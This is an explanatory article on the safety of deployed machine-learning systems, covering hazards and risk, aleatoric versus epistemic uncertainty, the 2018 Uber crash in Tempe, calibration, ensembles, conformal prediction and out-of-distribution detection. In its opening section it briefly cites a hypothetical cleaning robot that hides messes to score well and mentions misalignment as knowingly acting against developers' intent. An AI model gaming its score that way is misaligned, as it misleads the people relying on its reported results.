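# Safety of deployed AI systems: avoiding accidents under uncertainty

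## What an accident is and where uncertainty enters

Safety engineering for deployed AI systems aims to keep machines that rely on machine learning from harming people once those machines are in use. Machine learning produces a model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Driverless cars are the best-known such machines, but some aircraft, factory robots and medical devices also contain learned parts. The training examples never cover everything a machine will encounter, so much of the field concerns what the machine should do when its model may be wrong, and how its makers can show that it is safe enough to sell or operate.

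Most of the vocabulary comes from older safety engineering. An accident is an event in which a system causes harm that nobody intended, whether or not any part broke. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under some worst-case set of conditions in its environment. For example, a car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state even before the car in front brakes. Designers can influence the gap between the cars, but not when the driver in front brakes.

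Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, in which risk is an expected value:

$$R=\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. A machine that often bruises people can have the same $R$ as one that very rarely kills someone, which is a good reason to keep probability and severity separate, as engineers often do when they assess a hazard. Both also depend on the conditions in which the machine works, so its makers state an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) they designed it for.

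An attack is intended to cause harm, as when someone tampers with a road sign to make a car crash, and an accident is not. Misuse is harder to classify. The main car-industry standard on inadequate designs covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee and excludes cybersecurity threats, according to the scope in its Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*. It also excludes deliberate abuse, and the summary of the final draft at GlobalSpec, a library of standards, gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to fool a hands-on-wheel sensor. That driver presumably does not want to crash, so a crash would still be an accident in the sense used here, even though the standard does not cover it.

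Machine-learning researchers took up the word "accident" in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) applied it to cases where designers had a task in mind and the system they built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". In the paper's running example, an office cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, hide messes to score well, take too little care over things it can rarely ask about, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or use office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Part of the purpose was to move the discussion from superintelligent machines to problems that could be studied by experiment. The word's meaning has since narrowed. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, separates accidents from "misalignment", where a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, while the 2016 paper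 counted a robot that games its score as an accident risk.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 list with real cases, including two fatal car crashes. They attributed the decisive failures less to the algorithms than to the people and organisations around them. Their objection is fair, because a list sorted by steps in the design of an algorithm has no natural place for failures such as a manager never reviewing the camera footage.

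### The parts of a system and how they fail

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a deployed system as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. In a driverless car, sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw signals. Perception turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "bicycle". Prediction estimates each object's future path, planning chooses the car's own path among them, and actuators (brakes, steering, motor) carry it out. Runtime monitors check the other components during operation and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. Some can also order the car to stop in a stable state, called the minimal risk condition. People supervise the system and can also be hurt by it.

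Uncertainty enters at several points along this chain. Rueß and Burton mention streets that no specification can fully describe, lens flare in a camera image, manhole covers that return false radar echoes, and learned functions that seldom give precise results. Each step uses the previous step's output as its input, so information about uncertainty is lost unless someone designs the system to pass it along with the data.

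The simplest cause of an accident is a broken part, such as a failed camera or a leaking brake line. Engineers have long experience with these failures.

An accident can also happen when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) calls such inadequacies "functional insufficiencies", while a separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults. Many functional insufficiencies stem from what *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls a semantic gap, meaning that what people want from the machine is more varied than what they have written down. For example, "do not hit anyone" is hard to turn into a full specification for a camera and a neural network.

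Accidents can also happen because people misunderstand the system. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, drove into the side of a truck near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The car's software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also found that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and not understood its limits, as Raji and Dobbe recount. So one accident can have more than one of these causes.

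### Chance and lack of knowledge

A person can be equally unsure about two questions for different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would bet fifty-fifty on both, but could look up the answer only for the word. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance, as with the coin, aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, as with the word, epistemic. Which kind an uncertainty is can depend on what one can measure. Two kinds of object that look alike to a camera may be easy to tell apart once a radar reading is added, which shows that the uncertainty came from missing information rather than chance.

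For safety, it also helps to distinguish uncertainty about the context from uncertainty about the model. Context uncertainty means not knowing what situation the system is in or what others there will do. For example, a driver waiting at a junction may not know whether a car with its indicator on will really turn. This kind of uncertainty usually mixes chance and ignorance, since the other driver may not have decided yet, or may have decided and be giving signs that a better observer would read. Model uncertainty means not knowing whether the learned model is right about the situation. A driver who has only driven on dry roads may have always judged stopping distances correctly, but that experience doesn't show whether their judgment will be right on an icy bend. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" only for uncertainty about which type of model to fit. In the wider sense used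 here, it is another name for epistemic uncertainty.

A model's own confidence is a poor guide to model uncertainty unless it is calibrated, meaning the model is right as often as its confidence implies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an image classifier that wrongly labeled a picture "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

Textbooks often add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this cannot be squared with the way the field measures it. The standard measure splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$, given data $D$, with the help of a hidden fact $J$:

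$$H(Y\mid D)=H(Y\mid J,D)+I(J;Y\mid D)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew $J$, so it counts as chance. The other term is the uncertainty that knowing $J$ would remove, so it counts as lack of knowledge. Suppose all the training data come from one place, where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to $J$, while in another place $J$ alone determines the outcome. A million more examples from the training place would give no information about $J$, so the lack-of-knowledge term would stay at one bit, but a single observation from the other place would bring it to zero. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The driver at the icy bend has the second kind, which another year on dry roads would not reduce.

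Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the meanings researchers have given them. They define uncertainty in terms of the decision at hand, as the loss one should expect, given one's beliefs, after choosing the best available action. This definition suits safety work rather well because it shows which doubts matter. If a car cannot distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian in its lane, there is little uncertainty about whether to brake, since it should brake for either.

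### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 that evening, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

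The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber allowed the software to drive at up to 45 mph on non-highway routes the company had mapped in advance, day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. Its fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its log follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
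|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates: vehicle, other | Alternates: left lane, stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
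| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, but the perception system never labelled her a pedestrian or settled on another label.

The software's prediction rules made this much worse. It used an object's label to predict its path, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably travel along the lane, and an "other" would stay put. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions, a few seconds of which would have shown that the pedestrian was walking steadily from left to right. The repeated label changes were a sign that the classification was uncertain, but nothing in the design the NTSB describes used them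 as a reason to slow down. The planner instead received a series of definite, wrong paths.

Those paths did not require the planner to respond. The log shows the car slowing slightly, but this was for a right turn planned at the next intersection. At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

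Only then did the software register an emergency, which Uber had defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software's own braking was capped at the same limits, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By design, the software then held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if doing so would still prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

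Uber built in the delay because it feared false alarms and needless violent manoeuvres. The fear is understandable, since in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. It accepts that a pause may be reasonable in a system under development, but criticises Uber for combining the pause with a rule against braking just to make a crash less severe, and for removing other protection.

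Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were part of that protection. Uber switched them off in self-driving mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the others. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they overstate the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

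That left the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards it 34% of the time. Her last long glance lasted from six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It also listed as contributing factors the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

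The NTSB found that the operator was trained and knowledgeable, so ignorance of the software was not her problem. People are bad at monitoring automation, and they get worse the more rarely it fails. If anyone misunderstood the system, it was Uber, which treated one person with little to do as a dependable last defence. It had removed the second operator from its cars the previous autumn. Uber had some warning, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months up to February 2018.

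Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and to brake without the delay, even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the collision. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the new rules would have worked if the software had again failed to recognise her.

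## Estimating how unsure a model is

In Tempe, the system kept changing its label for the object it had detected, but Uber's planner received a single definite path each time. A planner can allow for this kind of uncertainty only if it is expressed as a number, and the number is useful only if it matches how often the model is wrong. Most neural networks already output a number that looks like such an estimate.

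### Confidence scores and calibration

A network that classifies objects computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_k$ into positive scores that add up to one:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network's logits for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle are 4, 2 and 0, its softmax scores are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scores resemble probabilities because softmax divides each logit's exponential by the sum of all three, which makes them add up to one. The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right.

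Training should in principle make a model's scores equal the true probabilities, because the usual training loss (the negative logarithm of the correct label's score) is lowest on average when they do. But once a large network has learned to classify almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising the correct labels' scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose because its scores became less reliable.

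For a confidence $\hat P$, a prediction $\hat Y$ and a true label $Y$, calibration means that

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p$$

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so engineers sort $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin $B_m$:

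$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

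The ECE is 0.10, so the model is overconfident by ten percentage points on average. Because an average can hide a large gap in one bin, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. This is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.12 here. A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is uninformative. The model in the table is right 77% of the time, so if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.77, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the confidence to pick out the errors.

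The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ after training, using held-out examples. With $T=2$, the three scores above become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and another's from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. However, the method applies the same $T$ to every input and assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out examples.

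### Disagreement between models

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect either chance or model uncertainty. Engineers can try to tell which by comparing several predictions for the same input, using either an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting, and leaving it on after training makes each run on the same input give a slightly different prediction. Engineers can therefore add Monte Carlo dropout to a finished network, but the results depend on the dropout rate and the network's design, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

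The comparison uses entropy, $H$, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and one bit when two labels have half each. For predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard estimate of model uncertainty as the total entropy minus the mean entropy:

$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\right]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H[p_m]$$

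Suppose ten networks each estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian. If all ten give 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as chance. If five networks give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still one bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the networks and count as model uncertainty. Young analysed the same split, and here the hidden fact is the network's weights.

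In practice, the two parts tend to rise and fall together. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested this split and one other and found that neither separates the two kinds of uncertainty, though ensembles trained from scratch came closest. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on a common set of images, where 1 would mean they ranked the images identically. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes another problem, "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the estimate of model uncertainty shrinks although the training data still have the same gaps.

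The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer. *UfM* (2026) reports this for networks that estimate distances from a robot's camera images. On 100 indoor sequences from a data set not used in training, a ten-member ensemble was confident in some areas where its errors were large. The paper's proposed method compares one network's distance estimates for the same surface as the camera moves. This reduced calibration error by 24–28% relative to the ensemble, but it caused some underconfidence about accurate estimates.

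Both methods also multiply the computing needed. In *GroupEnsemble*, a project of Mercedes-Benz and two universities, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) point out that dropout's running time grows in proportion to the number of runs and that an ensemble must also store every network. They consider this too much time and memory for real-time driving. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) tested two small embedded computers, Nvidia's Jetson TX2 and Nano. A single-run method took 9 to 19 milliseconds per input, and Monte Carlo dropout took 20 to 28 times as long, or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 4 to 10 metres in that time. Newer computers are faster, but the ratio stays much the same if the runs happen one after another.

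On the more recent Jetson AGX Orin, the moving-camera comparison in *UfM* used 3% of the ensemble's energy. In a separate test on a larger computer, it used 0.02% of the ensemble's memory. These figures presumably exclude the energy and memory used by the network itself, since a single network would already use about a tenth of what an ensemble of ten uses.

Extra runs bring less and less benefit. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured this in networks that label every pixel of an image. Ten dropout runs took 0.47 seconds and flagged errors almost as well as thirty. A five-member ensemble took 3.9 seconds. It had a lower calibration error than dropout, but it flagged errors less well than one network run on six altered copies of the image, which took 0.86 seconds. Low calibration error alone is therefore a poor reason to use an ensemble for deciding which cases a person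 should check.

Some of these methods do not fit on microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a network's latest output with its recent ones, which takes one run per input. One of its signals is how often the label has changed over the last few steps, as it did repeatedly before the Tempe crash.

### Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

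Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and makes the set large enough to leave out the correct label no more often than a chosen rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model, even a badly calibrated one. It has four steps.

1. Choose a score that is high when a prediction fits the truth badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the softmax score of the true label. For a predicted path, it can be the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
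2. Compute the score for $K$ calibration examples that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ and $\delta$ is the chosen error rate.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

The reasoning requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of the $K+1$ examples is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $K+1$. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest, so

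$$P\bigl(S_{\text{new}}\le S_{(k)}\bigr)=\frac{k}{K+1}\ge 1-\delta$$

With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new score has 100 equally likely ranks, and the set contains the true label in 90 of them. If the 90th score is 0.80, the set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.20. For a new object that gets 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for bicycle, 0.10 for vehicle and 0.05 for other, the set is pedestrian and bicycle, and a cautious planner would prepare for both.

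Strict error targets require a lot of calibration data. Because $k$ cannot exceed $K$, an error rate of $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta-1$ examples. That is 9 examples for an error rate of 10% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer examples, the method can keep its guarantee only by including every label.

The guarantee also holds only on average, across both new inputs and the calibration sets engineers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) drew 1,000 different calibration sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. Average coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contained the correct label, was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets produced a threshold that reached 90%. Engineers can fix this by raising the threshold slightly, which brought that share to 90.4% and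 increased the average prediction set only from 1.8 to 2.0 labels.

Coverage is harder to achieve in each kind of situation than on average. For example, if coverage is 95% in the 90% of cases where other cars drive straight, but 45% in the 10% where they turn, average coverage is still 90%.

Valid sets can also be too large to help. The same work used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore, to predict where road users would be six seconds later, assuming each kept its speed and heading. Reaching 90% coverage required a circle with a radius of 24 metres, several times the width of a lane. A better prediction model would give smaller circles. Engineers can also add the conformal step to an ensemble or dropout. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), this brought the coverage of both close to a 95% target.

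### Adjusting the threshold after errors

The exchangeability assumption fails when conditions change during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore proposed adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the working rate at step $t$, which starts at $\alpha$ and sets the threshold at the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the scores. If the set misses the truth, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

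$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

With a 10% target and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.055. With the same 99 scores as before, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest to the 95th, and the sets grow. Each correct set then raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, so nine correct sets undo one miss. Three misses in a row at the start push $\alpha_t$ below zero. Under the convention in *When World Models Lie* (2026), the threshold then becomes infinite and the set includes every possibility.

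That convention makes a long-run guarantee possible without any assumption about the data. A set that includes everything cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again, and an empty set always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps and dividing by $\lambda T$ gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

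In the example, the right-hand side is $19/T$, so after 1,900 steps the error rate is certain to be within one percentage point of 10%.

For safety, this is weaker than it sounds. A system could meet the target by giving a set that includes every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The sets also grow only after a miss, and in a car that miss may already have caused an accident. A larger $\lambda$ makes the sets adapt faster but also makes them fluctuate more. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), does not require engineers to know how fast conditions are changing, but its bound on coverage over short periods assumes that coverage varies smoothly with the threshold.

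The system must also receive the true outcome after each prediction. It can record where another car went six seconds later, but it may never get data showing whether a distant object was a pedestrian. The microcontroller method of Lamaakal and colleagues doesn't need true labels because it tracks a quantile of its own uncertainty scores. This can control how often the device gives no answer, but not how often its answers are wrong.

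### What happens when conditions shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differ from the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse on such data, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Recent measurements on driving data show the same pattern.

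In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that find objects around a car, one using cameras and one using lidar. They fitted several corrections to the detectors' scores on normal nuScenes data, then added ten kinds of artificial disturbance to the sensor data, at three strengths. The table gives the calibration error in per cent when each type of object has its own correction. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the success rate observed for similar scores. The method in the last row also accounts for how closely an object resembles those seen in training.

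| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with resemblance | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

With isotonic regression applied, the disturbances more than doubled the camera detector's error and nearly quadrupled the lidar detector's. But both errors stayed below those of the uncorrected detectors on normal data, so a correction fitted in good conditions is still useful. Taking resemblance into account helped only a little here, but it cut the camera detector's error from 5.1% to 3.6% when the researchers trained and corrected the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

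Ensembles and dropout did not help these detectors even on normal data. The camera detector's error was 9.1% with an ensemble and 9.5% with dropout, against 8.6% for the single uncorrected network. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the predictions, because it lumps together small neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence on whether ensembles improve calibration.

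Conformal sets also lose coverage when new data differ from the calibration data. In *A Unified Perspective*, sets with a 90% target covered 87% of ImageNet photographs with mild added noise and 50% of those with the heaviest noise. On nuScenes, a threshold calibrated on road users driving straight covered only 66.9% of those that were turning. An allowance for the shift raised coverage on turns to 96.9%, but it increased the radius of the prediction circle from about 20 to 37 metres, and engineers have to choose the size of the allowance in advance. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore barely changed the prediction errors, because they depended on how vehicles moved rather than on the city.

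*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion, which its tests only partly support. A threshold set on slow traffic covered 99.8% of fast traffic, but fast traffic was easier to predict, and a threshold set on fast traffic might well have covered too little of the slow traffic. In another test, coverage stayed at about 90% in pedestrian scenes absent from training, but the calibration examples came from those same scenes, so the result is better evidence for recalibrating in a new place than for resistance to change.

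If engineers know which kinds of situation may occur but not how often, they can set the threshold for the worst of them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The method reached its coverage target in every mixture, while the standard method missed it in some. However, its prediction sets were much larger than necessary, and it doesn't protect against kinds of situation that weren't included.

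In medicine, the best calibration method can change with the camera or clinic. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on eight models that interpret medical images. For most models tested on photographs of the retina, a method's rank on familiar data was unrelated or inversely related to its rank on data from elsewhere. A hospital therefore needs some labelled images of its own to choose a method safely, rather than relying on the maker's results alone.

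For robots, confidence about the whole task matters most. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, calls a robot calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence. Confidence scores for single movements may not be calibrated in this sense. *CalVLA* (2026) describes how a robot can miss an object with its gripper and carry on with high scores, because it learned to imitate demonstrated movements, not to predict whether they would succeed. *CalVLA* trains the scores to be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at a similar point in time, but it does not test whether a robot would do better if it stopped or tried again when its score was low.

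## Recognising unfamiliar situations and failing components

A confidence score means little when conditions differ from those in which engineers calibrated it. A deployed system therefore also needs to check whether its sensors still work and its surroundings resemble those its makers planned for.

### Checking the operational design domain

The easiest checks compare a measurement with a stated limit. A car can compare its speed with a maximum and its position with the edge of the mapped area. Weather is harder to check because engineers must first turn a limit such as Uber's exclusion of heavy rain into a number. That number could be the share of lidar pulses that raindrops scatter back, or the greatest distance at which the camera can still detect lane markings. The second is probably more useful because it measures how the rain affects the system.

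The map needs checking too, because roadworks can make it wrong overnight. A car can compare the kerbs and lane lines its sensors detect with those in the map. A lasting mismatch suggests that the map is out of date or that the car has misjudged its position.

A dirty lens or a frozen picture is harder to notice than a dead camera, because data still arrive at the usual rate. Software can look for a picture that doesn't change while the car is moving, a loss of sharp edges, or objects that the radar detects but the camera doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, also mentions a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible on either scale, so a check for impossible values would miss this fault.

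A system can pass all these checks even when its model has not learned to handle the situation. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain from the part of it that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it, either because there were only a handful of training images of it or because of how engineers configured the training. Checks on weather, maps and sensors cannot find these gaps in what the model has learned. In Tempe the car was inside its domain and reported no sensor fault, so nothing would have triggered a domain monitor.

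### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors use the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes just before the output. Engineers run the training data through the finished network and record the features' mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input $x$ with features $f(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

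$$d^2(x)=(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean of the training data, relative to the usual amount of variation. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an input that differs from the mean by 0.5 scores 0.25 if the difference is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second. If the training data form separate clusters, the mean may lie in an empty region between them, and it can be better to measure the distance to the input's nearest neighbours in the training data.

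The energy score uses the logits $z_k$ instead:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The logits of 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier softmax example give an energy of −4.14. Logits of 1, −1 and −3 give the same softmax scores (0.87, 0.12 and 0.02) but an energy of −1.14, because the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Networks tend to produce larger logits for inputs like those in training, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The score takes almost no time to compute, but a network that produces large logits for the wrong label will also give a low energy, so the score won't flag the error.

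Reconstruction error requires a second network, called an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it only on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average difference between the original and the copy. But this difference also depends on how detailed the image is, so an autoencoder may rebuild a bank of fog well without having been trained on fog, and rebuild an ordinary hedge badly.

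### Alarm rates and rare events

A detector's true alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Raising the threshold for an alarm lowers both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

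*SAFE* (2025) compared several scores for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones by simulated robot arms. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arms. The distance scores measured how much closer an attempt's features were to those of past failures than to those of past successes.

| Score | Area, tasks used in training | Area, new tasks |
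|---|---|---|
| Model's own output probabilities (best version) | 56% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbours (best version) | 81% | 74% |
| Small network trained on successes and failures | 81% | 78% |

The first row averages only two of the four test sets because the method did not apply to the other two. Both distance scores worked less well on new tasks, where even successful attempts can produce unfamiliar features.

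Even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with a false alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 frames it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and $9{,}999\times0.05\approx500$ false ones, so about 1 alarm in 530 is real. At ten frames a second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 familiar frames.

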